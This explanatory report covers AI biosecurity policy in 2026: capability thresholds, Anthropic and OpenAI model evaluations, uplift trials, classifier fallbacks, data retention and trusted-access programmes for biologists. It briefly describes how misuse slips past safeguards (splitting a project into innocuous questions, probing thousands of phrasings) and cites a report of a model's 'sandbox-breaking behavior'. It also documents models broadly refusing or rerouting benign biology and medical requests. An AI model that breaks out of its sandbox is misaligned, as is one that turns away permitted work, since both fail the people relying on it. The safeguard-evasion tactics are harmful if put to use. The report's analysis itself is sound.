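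Anthropic's CB-1 is closer to OpenAI's High than to either of DeepMind's levels, which makes the companies' findings hard to compare. Anthropic treats several of its models as having reached CB-1, whereas DeepMind said in July 2026 that it had not yet found a model at its critical level. Google's models may be weaker in biology or safer, or the two companies may have judged similar models by different criteria.

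### From tests to safeguards: Claude Mythos 5.1

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but fewer restrictions, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two covers every step from tests to safeguards.

Anthropic assessed the risk on the Mythos 5.1 form of the model rather than Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's safeguards block some of the questions that matter most, so testing it would have given a misleading picture of the model's ability.

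It then ran separate tests for each threshold. In some, experts and non-experts questioned the model about weapons work, and experts judged how useful its help was. Others were automated. Anthropic's automated tests for CB-2 use harmless tasks that require advanced biological skill. In one, the model has to work out how a set of RNA sequences behaves and design new ones. In another, it predicts whether altered versions of AAV, a virus that gene therapies use as a carrier, can still package their genetic cargo.

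Anthropic weighed the results without letting any single score decide the outcome. It judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities and, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2.

Anthropic chose the safeguards last. It gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5, and opened Mythos 5.1 to approved biologists through a verification programme, so the finding changed nothing for most users. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, the company had already judged that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed CB-1, partly because it could give specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time.

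The CB-2 judgement was more difficult. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent group examined the public evidence and agreed with Anthropic that the model had probably not crossed the threshold. But the reviewers found that Anthropic's conclusion depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. In a panel that small, one expert's change of mind could matter a great deal.

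The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had not drawn out the model's full ability. In the RNA task, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had up to two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the units of text that models read and write. The tokens cost $50 at Fable 5.1's prices, and the reviewers estimated that the humans had received two to ten times as many resources as the model. Models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, so a larger allowance might have raised its score. The reviewers could not tell whether it would have, and recommended that Anthropic publish scores at several levels of spending.

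They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risk, although it had given outside testers a near-final version to assess other dangers. That omission matters more for CB-2 than for CB-1. Biologists will notice the restrictions and complain if Anthropic wrongly decides that a model has reached a threshold, but there may be no sign of the opposite mistake until somebody misuses the model.

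### How Mythos 5 could help experts and still fall short of CB-2

In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. The two statements are compatible because CB-2 is about whether a model can replace an expert, and a model can help a team significantly without doing that.

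Anthropic worries about a well-funded team of recent PhDs. A strong model could find papers, analyse data and suggest why an experiment had failed, which might save the team months. The team would still need a world-class specialist to tell which of many plausible designs was worth pursuing. If the model has poor judgement on such questions, the team will work much faster but may never get past the hardest step. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that Anthropic's case rested mostly on weaknesses of this kind, in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice.

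Anthropic revised the wording of the threshold on May 26, 2026, two weeks before it published the Mythos 5 card, "to better track the threat model of concern". According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, the earlier wording focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the revision a clarification, not a change of substance.

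That is hard to accept entirely. A model that significantly uplifts well-resourced threat actors sounds much like one that assists expert-backed teams, so Anthropic would have found it harder to defend its June judgement under the earlier description. There is still a good argument for the new wording, because the worst outcome would be for many more groups to become able to make a novel pandemic agent, and this may depend more on replacing a specialist whom a group lacks than on speeding up everyone else. The drawback is that a model can now become steadily more useful to skilled attackers without crossing any threshold designed for them.

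gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* reports that Anthropic introduced protective measures against both known and novel weapons, even though it thought Mythos 5 had reached only CB-1. The article objects that weak tests bias the decision towards "not crossed", because they give a developer little evidence that a model has reached a high threshold. It proposes intermediate warning levels, so that uncertain evidence would lead to more caution.

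DeepMind's tracked level serves a different purpose from the proposal's warning levels, despite the resemblance. It marks an ability to cause smaller harms, while the warning levels would mark growing evidence of an ability to cause very large ones.

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than its strongest models, Anthropic was also unsure how much the model would help people who already had relevant expertise. It considered the uplift limited for people who otherwise could not develop such weapons.

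### Restricting a model because nobody can rule the danger out

Developers sometimes apply the safeguards for a threshold before they know whether a model has reached it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of measures to protect the model's weights and guard against its misuse for weapons.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4, as summarised on a researcher's website, covers trials in which people planned how to acquire a weapon, questioning by experts, virology problems and tests of whether the model could get around DNA screening. The results did not establish that the model had reached the threshold. But Anthropic wrote in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that, because scores were improving, it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would uplift people with a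 basic scientific education.

Under a precautionary decision, a developer restricts a model unless it has good evidence that the model is safe, instead of waiting for evidence of danger as it normally would. Poor tests then lead to more restrictions, which gives the developer a reason to improve its tests.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and turned on the corresponding safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A month earlier, OpenAI had forecast that a model would reach this level. It had already put early versions of the safeguards on models such as o3, which it considered below High.

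Safeguards take time to prepare, because a developer has to build classifiers, train reviewers and find out how often the system blocks harmless questions. A company that waited until it was certain a model was dangerous might have only untested safeguards for it. OpenAI says in its framework that it will begin work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. Google DeepMind (2025) says it normally applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level.

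Legitimate users may lose access because of a danger that turns out not to exist. In 2025 Anthropic tried to limit this by blocking only a narrow class of information, and that September it was still applying this protection only to the Opus 4 family. The classifiers on later models have been much broader.

Neither company is known to have published how much doubt justifies a precautionary decision. In May 2025, doubt about novices led Anthropic to turn on a new level of protection. In September 2026, it had "some uncertainty" about CB-2 and kept the existing biological safeguards. Anthropic may have been much more confident the second time, but without a probability, or at least a stated standard, outsiders cannot tell whether it was equally cautious.

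### What experiments with people have found

Much of the concern about novices comes from tests in which a model answers questions on its own. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed one that asks how to troubleshoot virology experiments. Anthropic reported that, within a year, Claude went from scoring below world-class experts on this test to scoring comfortably above them. But a high score does not show that a novice could use the model's knowledge.

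Anthropic ran trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer mistakes that would have ruined the plan. A similar experiment in 2023 found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a language model, so the newer models appear to have made a real difference to planning.

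In 2024 Anthropic also went beyond written plans with a small pilot in a real laboratory, where eight people attempted basic biology procedures, some with Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift. All the participants did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, which led Anthropic to suggest that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people think. With only eight participants and fairly basic tasks, the pilot is weak evidence either way.

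In February, Hong and colleagues (2026) published a much larger laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus, and the main outcome was how many completed the core sequence.

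Very few participants finished, only 5.2% of the group with models (about four people) and 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five). The models produced no visible benefit on the main measure, but a moderate effect could go undetected with numbers this small. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher rate.

The researchers also looked at the separate tasks, where more people succeeded. The group with models did better on four of the five, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that models increased success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best estimate is a modest benefit, but the trial is also compatible with no benefit, or with models reducing success by about a quarter.

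*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer-based work published the same month, found a far larger effect. The researchers gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The researchers had results from experts with only the internet on four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them.

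Both results can be right, because the studies asked people to do different things. In a computer-based task, the answer is the finished product, so a novice can succeed by recognising a good answer from the model and submitting it. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that much of the skill came from the models. In laboratory work, a novice with a correct instruction still needs the tacit skill to carry it out, and must describe any problem well enough for the model to help.

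The two studies also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues could give credit for each correct answer, but the laboratory trial's main measure counted only participants who completed the whole core sequence. Someone who did four steps well and failed the fifth could count as a failure, even if the model had helped with all four.

Neither study tested the models that developers were restricting by the second half of 2026. Both appeared before Anthropic released Mythos 5, and no published laboratory trial with novices is known to have used a 2026 model. Newer models might give better advice, or participants might have become better at asking for it. But novices may be limited mainly by their manual skill, in which case better advice would add little.

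People who think developers restrict too much can point out that the larger laboratory trial found no clear uplift, while the restrictions definitely burden biologists. Those who favour caution can reply that the estimated effect was positive, that a large effect remains possible, and that the computer-based results show how much useful knowledge the models already contain. The laboratory trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that a 2026 model is safe to release without restrictions, because the models have improved and an attack would require only one novice to succeed.

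The experiments help even less with CB-2, because their participants were novices and at that threshold Anthropic is worried about trained scientists with money and time. A comparable trial would need to give skilled biologists a difficult but harmless research problem, with and without the model, probably for weeks or months. Without such a trial, decisions about the most dangerous users will continue to depend on automated proxy tests and the opinions of a few experts.

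## What can the general public still ask?

A developer that decides to restrict a model's biology skills can train the model to limit its answers, or use separate systems to check each request and response. OpenAI and Anthropic do both. By default, OpenAI mainly limits how much detail the public gets, while Anthropic mainly limits which model answers.

### Less detail or a weaker model

The cautious default that OpenAI promised in June 2025 covers virology experiments, immunology and genetic engineering. People can still ask about these topics, but the models should leave out laboratory steps and troubleshooting advice. For example, if a student asks how scientists weaken a virus to make a vaccine, the model should explain the principle without giving a protocol. OpenAI's monitors and human reviewers are meant to catch what the models' training missed.

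OpenAI still seems to withhold some biology answers from the public. It offers approved organisations GPT-Rosalind-6, the less restricted version of GPT-6 Astra, and would have little reason to do so if the public model already answered every biology question.

Anthropic uses classifiers to check each request to Fable, its strongest line of public models. When a classifier flags a biology request, the system sends it to a less capable model in the Opus series, which answers as fully as it can. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request. A Claude model can also decline a request without any classifier involved. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains the difference to software developers.

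An expert who gets a general answer from OpenAI's model may be able to fill in the missing steps, but she may not know what the model left out. If Anthropic reroutes her question to a weaker model, she knows that the weaker model has answered, but she can't easily come up with an idea that only the stronger model would have had.

### How the classifier draws the line

Anthropic first writes rules, which it calls the classifier's constitution, to separate allowed content from content it wants to restrict. Staff create training examples from the rules and train the classifier on them. The classifier can then wrongly flag a request that the rules allow (a false positive) or miss one that they restrict (a false negative).

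Anthropic divides biology requests into four groups. Its classifier should flag dual-use and clearly harmful requests, and let clearly benign ones through. The fourth group is a safety margin next to the dual-use group, made up of requests that are very likely benign but that Anthropic blocks anyway.

The margin exists because no classifier sorts every request correctly and attackers try to make dangerous requests look ordinary. If Anthropic put the boundary exactly where dual-use research begins, a small error could let a dangerous request through. With a margin, most small errors affect harmless questions instead. A more accurate classifier allows a narrower margin, but narrowing the margin without improving the classifier reduces false positives by adding false negatives.

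Besides the user's latest message, the classifiers also check files, web search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A request to tidy a bibliography could therefore trigger a fallback if the papers in it are about virology.

When Anthropic's own apps fall back from Fable to Opus, the user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered. The conversation stays with Opus unless the user switches back to Fable, but the original question is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or send it to a weaker model themselves.

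People who use Fable through another company's software may get less information about a switch to Opus. That company has to set up the fallback, or its software will receive a refusal. Bricken and colleagues' launch-day guide adds that if the classifier acts before Fable has produced any text, a streamed reply begins with the Opus answer and doesn't mark the switch. The company could find the switch in its usage records, but its customers would learn of it only if the company told them.

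At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before Fable produced any output. By September 2026 it was charging for these requests in biology, saying this would disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge makes it more expensive to test thousands of phrasings in search of one that works. It also means a biologist can pay for a question Fable never answered, and then pay separately for the Opus reply.

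### Fable 5 before and after August 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with almost all biology blocked. Its earlier classifiers had covered only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain the narrower coverage was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

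Its example was a test with AAV, a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic had not trained models of Fable's class for the task, but they were better than sophisticated models built for work on proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Gene therapy researchers need this ability, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

The broad block also let Anthropic release Fable 5 sooner. The company estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. It reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback. But that average is a poor guide to how often biologists were affected. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI had nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions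 refused.

Some of the anger at the launch was about hidden limits on AI development work, not about biology. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that researchers were incensed because some of the downgrades would be invisible, but Anthropic notified users when it rerouted biology requests (Fortune, 2026). The limits on AI development work applied to about 0.03% of traffic by Anthropic's estimate, and pharmaphorum noted that the company soon stopped hiding them.

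On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's constitution. Over several weeks, staff had described benign uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the number of biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

Fable 5 could now explain a blood test, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks. Anthropic kept its restrictions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and its help page also lists drug design. Scientists in these fields can apply for fuller access through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program.

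In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% as a reduction in how often the safeguards flagged benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. In August, the figure had covered all biology-related fallbacks. The two would be close if nearly all the fallbacks had come from such simple questions, which is plausible for a public app. In that case, the improvement would mostly have helped patients and students, and a virologist would have noticed much less of it.

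### The rules in November 2026

Anthropic's current public model in this line is Fable 5.2, released in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1's in Anthropic's early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. They still block most biology research tasks.

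The restrictions have also spread to Anthropic's cheaper Opus models. Anthropic released Opus 5 without a biology fallback because it judged the model less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries. Anthropic gave the stronger Opus 5.5 classifiers like Fable's, and the company's own test scores suggest why. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6% on a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, while Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can access, scored 79.1%.

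| Model | Who can use it | What happens to a dual-use biology request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The public | In most cases the classifier sends it to Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The public | The classifier sends it to Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | The public | Opus 5 answers, unless the request falls under narrower safeguards like those on Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | Mythos answers, under safeguards designed for professional research |

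Members of the public can still ask Claude about virology. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* confirms that Opus 5 does not switch to another model when asked about biology, chemistry or the life sciences, so users can go to it directly. However, Anthropic denies the public its strongest models' help with such questions.

Two people who ask the same question may be treated differently. Anthropic says it considers "account trust signals" as part of its efforts to reduce false positives on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but it does not list these signals on its help page.

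### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users send one million biology requests, 100 of them malicious. The classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. An improved version raises 85% fewer false alarms and catches as many malicious requests.

| | Original classifier | Improved classifier |
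|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests caught | 95 | 95 |
| Malicious requests missed | 5 | 5 |
| Other requests flagged | 19,998 | About 3,000 |
| All alarms | 20,093 | About 3,095 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 99.5% | 97% |

With the improvement, about 17,000 fewer people are interrupted, but 97% of the remaining alarms are false. At least half of the alarms would be real only if the classifier flagged no more than about one in 10,000 harmless requests.

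The example assumes that the improved classifier misses no additional malicious requests. If it caught 90 instead of 95, misses would double from five to ten. Whether 17,000 fewer interruptions would justify that depends on what someone could do with five more answers. Anthropic says it checked that the revised classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but its August post doesn't give a miss rate.

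Anthropic's 85% figure is a reduction in the number of fallbacks. The company did not publish the numbers needed to calculate what share of the remaining fallbacks are false.

Anthropic also uses "false positive" more narrowly than the example does, counting only cases where the classifier flags content outside the restricted subjects. If a vaccine researcher asks a virology question and the classifier reroutes it, the classifier has worked as intended, however good her reasons. Anthropic could therefore reduce its false positives to zero and still reroute virology questions from every researcher who uses Fable.

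Because a flag is such weak evidence about any one user, the consequence should be mild. A fallback is fairly mild, since an innocent user still gets an answer, but closing an account over one flag would be too harsh.

### Researchers' complaints and Anthropic's reply

The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes harmless requests triggering Fable 5's safeguards and some sessions stopping mid-task. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocked the launch on social media: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." Overblocking became a running joke, and one observer claimed that even after the August revision, Fable 5 would not explain how babies are made.

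A researcher writing for Origin reported that he can trigger the classifier whatever he asks, because his AI agents begin each task by reading his notes, which include his research history in one of the restricted fields. "I can barely use Fable", he wrote, and he pointed to a similar account from someone doing legitimate medical AI work. A narrower list of restricted subjects would not fully solve this, because a virologist's notes would still discuss virology.

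Anthropic conceded at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate legitimate users. It has also shown what those users are missing by reporting that its own protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. In August it published further results from its Mythos and Opus models and acknowledged in *Claude accelerates protein design* that life-science research tasks were blocked in its most capable model.

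An AI company's defence for limiting its model's answers on biology is that misuse could be catastrophic. A researcher who gets a weaker answer loses time and can complain until the company changes the rule, but nobody can undo an epidemic. If the harms differ this much, it makes sense to restrict many legitimate requests to prevent one dangerous misuse.

This is a good reason to err towards caution, but it cannot settle how much to block, since the threat of a large enough catastrophe would justify blocking almost anything. How much to block depends on how much more an attacker could achieve with Fable than with Opus 5, which anyone can ask about virology. Anthropic believes the difference is significant, but as the laboratory trials showed, nobody has measured it well. Patients can also die because research is delayed, even though no one can identify those who would have received a drug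 sooner. The argument for a broad block was strongest in June, when the alternative was to release nothing, and it weakens the longer qualified scientists have to wait for another way to get access.

### Monitoring needs stored data

Classifiers are poor at catching a project that someone has split into small questions. Each question may look like coursework, and the person may spread them over several weeks and different accounts. To see the pattern, a developer has to keep the conversations for a while and compare them.

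Many businesses used to avoid this through zero data retention, in which the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers. With Fable 5, Anthropic ended that option for its strongest models and began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looks at it. The company deletes the data after that period in almost all cases, with exceptions for safety investigations and legal obligations.

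Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards as subject to this rule. Opus 5.5 has similar biology classifiers but is not on the list, so customers can keep their existing retention settings when they use it.

Companies in regulated industries objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the rule made it hard for businesses to use the models with sensitive information. The law may bar a bank or a law firm from letting an outsider read its files, even for safety purposes. Anthropic responded in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it designed with more than 100 customers. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

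Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can store the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons capabilities and the use of stolen passwords. When they find any, they alert the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

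Alerting the customer should work well when the culprit is a rogue employee or a thief using a company's account, because the company wants to catch them and knows what its staff are supposed to be doing. It would help less if the company itself is a front for an attacker, since the alert would go to the people under suspicion. Anthropic's real-time classifiers would still apply to such a customer. But Anthropic does not explain in its announcement when, if ever, it would step in after a customer ignored an alert, or how it would connect suspicious activity across several customers.

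In November 2026 the system was still in private beta, with customers including Stripe and Salesforce. Until it is ready, Anthropic lets eligible businesses use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications, and can withdraw this permission for misuse. This means Anthropic does not keep the records of these customers' use that it says it needs to detect the most sophisticated misuse. Individual users do not have this option, and Anthropic keeps their Fable conversations for at least 30 days.

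## Who gets fuller access, and on what terms?

Scientists who get answers that lack detail or come from a weaker model can apply to a trusted access programme, which relaxes some restrictions for vetted users. OpenAI runs several of these programmes for biology and Anthropic runs one. The terms of these programmes can exclude scientists as effectively as a classifier can.

A hypothetical applicant might be an eight-person vaccine laboratory at a public university in Ghana. It is developing a vaccine from a weakened virus and wants a model to analyse its genetic data and suggest why experiments fail. It has a biosafety officer and a modest grant, but no security staff and no contract with an AI company.

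### OpenAI's early special access programme

OpenAI first offered fuller access to existing customers. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help page from around the time of ChatGPT agent, the company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work, and offers a less restricted version of its services to select institutions that have service agreements with it. Before granting access, OpenAI reviews the institution's biosafety and security controls and the institution's planned work.

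Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas. The models still block anything associated with weapons or other acute risks, the ordinary usage policies still apply, and OpenAI monitors closely for abuse.

Institutions request an application from their OpenAI account representative. The Ghanaian laboratory has no account representative, so it could not request one, however good its science or safety record.

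### The contract for Trusted Access for Biology Research

OpenAI has since put an application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, on its website. The form covers the company's mainline models. Organisations that want its most capable biology models must apply for GPT-Rosalind instead. Applicants do not need an OpenAI account, so the laboratory can at least apply. It must prove the identity of the person applying, their connection to the university and their authority to act for it. Its research must fit the university's mission, and OpenAI can ask for more documents before approval and at any time afterwards.

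Customers may do biomedical research, public-health work, genomics and supervised teaching, and may develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests, but only for the work they described in their application. They must report any material change to what they wrote on the form, so the laboratory would have to tell OpenAI if it later took on a different project. Failing to report a change is a material breach of the customer's whole agreement with OpenAI, which could put a university's other OpenAI services at risk.

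OpenAI does not list on the form what approved customers can ask that the public cannot, or which requests stay blocked even for them. A laboratory would find out how useful its access is only by using it.

Customers must also guarantee that they have controls against insider risk, the danger that somebody with legitimate access will misuse it. OpenAI names three:

- policies on misconduct, with a way to report it, such as an anonymous channel
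- basic precautions, such as regular reviews of who has access, separation of duties for people with special privileges, and background checks where appropriate
- a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme

A drug company probably has a department for each of these. In a laboratory of eight, the principal investigator may well approve the accounts, use the model and review everyone's activity, which leaves little separation of duties. The laboratory could name its biosafety officer as the responsible person and rely on the university's misconduct office, but it would still be giving a legal guarantee about systems it does not run.

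The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any misuse, any violation of the terms, and any actual or suspected unauthorised access. This would include a student borrowing a colleague's login for an afternoon. The terms don't make clear when the 24 hours begin. If somebody broke into the account on Friday night and the laboratory noticed on Monday, it would already have missed the deadline on a literal reading. OpenAI would probably be reasonable about this, though the terms don't require it to be. A short deadline does make sense, because OpenAI may be able to cut off an intruder who is still asking questions.

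The indemnity is a heavier burden. If "any use" of the customer's credentials violates the terms, the customer must cover what OpenAI has to pay other people as a result, including reasonable lawyers' fees. The clause overrides any conflicting term in the main agreement and sets no upper limit. It isn't limited to use by the customer's own staff, so OpenAI could argue that it covers use by someone who stole a password. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to such a clause. A public university in Ghana might qualify for this exemption, but it would need legal advice to confirm that.

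OpenAI may take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or business. It can suspend or terminate access at any time without a refund, demand more documents or add new conditions. The terms do not provide for a notice period, a statement of reasons or an appeal. OpenAI can also change the terms by posting a new version on the web page, and customers who keep using the programme accept the changes.

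A developer needs to be able to suspend an account immediately, because a month's notice would give an attacker another month to work. But that doesn't justify denying an innocent customer a review afterwards. Without one, a laboratory could lose access halfway through a study and never learn why. OpenAI could suspend accounts immediately and still promise to give reasons and hear an appeal within, say, two weeks.

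### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and drug discovery, on April 16, 2026, in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*. At first, only qualified business customers in the United States could use it. OpenAI was already working with Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute. OpenAI judged applicants on three principles: beneficial use, strong governance and safety oversight, and controlled access with good security.

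OpenAI's application form from the preview period, *Request access*, required an organisation to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, name someone accountable for safety, give access only to people with a defined need for it, and withdraw that access promptly when the need ended. The person applying also had to go through a government ID check.

In April, the Ghanaian laboratory would have been ineligible because of its location alone. OpenAI opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide in early June, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The company also began offering an OpenAI-managed workspace to qualified organisations without an Enterprise account, as it announced in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. This removed a second obstacle for small applicants. The preview ended on September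 11, and OpenAI's published prices took effect on October 5.

On most tasks, the specialised model was only slightly better than the general one. In OpenAI's own tests, the June version of GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% on medicinal chemistry against 25.1% for GPT-5.5, and 21.6% against 20.4% on long analyses of genetic data. The gap was larger for troubleshooting and improving laboratory protocols, at 63.2% against 55.8%, which is the work the Ghanaian laboratory most needs help with. Much of the benefit probably comes from the model being allowed to answer more questions, since the newest version has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra.

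By November 2026, OpenAI had divided GPT-Rosalind into two tiers, which it describes in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

| | Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind Research |
|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Everyday science, such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments | Frontier biological work |
| Models | Rosalind 5.5, with safeguards specific to this tier | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of organisations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research |
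| Monitoring | Stricter | Less strict |
| Approval | A review of the organisation | A further review, even for existing Discovery customers |

Tiers like these are a form of managed access, for which the Nuclear Threat Initiative has published a general framework. OpenAI monitors the less capable tier more strictly, but Research customers have passed a more demanding review. OpenAI seems to be relying on checks before approval for Research customers and on monitoring after approval for customers in the less capable tier.

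To get approval, someone authorised to represent the organisation must apply and complete the verification. An owner or administrator then accepts the terms and the price, and the organisation turns the model on for each approved user. OpenAI warns that one laboratory's approval does not cover everyone with a university email address. Approved users may use the model only for internal work, and may not share their credentials or build a product that lets outsiders use it.

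OpenAI's separate Rosalind Academic Plan offers free seats that the head of a laboratory can apply for directly. It is open only to laboratories at US universities, so the Ghanaian laboratory doesn't qualify, although the plan would otherwise suit it almost perfectly. The laboratory would instead have to apply as an organisation, persuade the university to sign, and pay. If it succeeded, it would most likely get Discovery, which covers much of what it needs but includes neither of the Research models.

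### Rosalind Biodefense

In May 2026 OpenAI announced a programme for people who build defences against biological threats. It also extended GPT-Rosalind to selected US government bodies and allied partners with public-health or biodefence missions. OpenAI pays for approved developers' access and helps them launch their tools. Early partners in the wider effort include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and CEPI, an international coalition that works to speed up vaccine development.

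The *Rosalind Biodefense Program* is the Ghanaian laboratory's best chance of fuller access from OpenAI. Qualified applicants anywhere can apply, API use is free, and OpenAI explicitly welcomes academic groups, non-profits and small companies. Vaccines fall under medical countermeasures, one of the listed subjects. The application covers the team, the budget, biosecurity and control over access, with up to 2,500 characters per answer, so a small team could fill it in without hiring a consultant.

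The programme has two drawbacks for the laboratory. OpenAI wants projects whose results the public can use as widely as possible, and encourages teams to share findings early. A university that hopes to license its vaccine to a manufacturer may hesitate to agree, and early sharing can be unwise in dual-use research. OpenAI also says it receives too many applications to give detailed feedback on rejected ones. Applicants may revise and resubmit a proposal, but they have to guess what was wrong with it.

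It is also unclear how the programme fits with OpenAI's other rules. OpenAI wants participants to create products that strengthen society's defences, but its general terms for GPT-Rosalind forbid products that give outside users access to the model. A team could use the model to build an outbreak forecast and then publish it, but would presumably need separate permission to let health ministries question the model themselves.

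### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic's programme grew out of export controls on two of its models. Days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the US government blocked both for foreign users. Anthropic had no immediate way to check users' identities, so it withdrew the models from everyone, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. When the export controls on Mythos 5 ended, the company restored access for a set of US organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

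Some biologists blamed Anthropic for the government's intervention. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argued that the company had made strong public claims about biological risk but offered poor public evidence that its models were competent at biology. The biologist feared these claims would bring harsh regulation of AI and existing biotechnology. The essay appeared before the verification programme opened, and Anthropic has since narrowed the restrictions that blocked questions about health and coursework. But the worry about government involvement still matters, because Anthropic developed the programme with the US government.

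The programme gives life-science professionals access to Mythos-class models for research and development. *Expanding support for scientists* announces that Anthropic has enrolled the first participants, but does not explain how it chose them, what part the government plays in the decisions, or whether scientists outside the United States can take part. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, it expected to open enrolment soon. *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*, an article by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, described the programme as invite-only.

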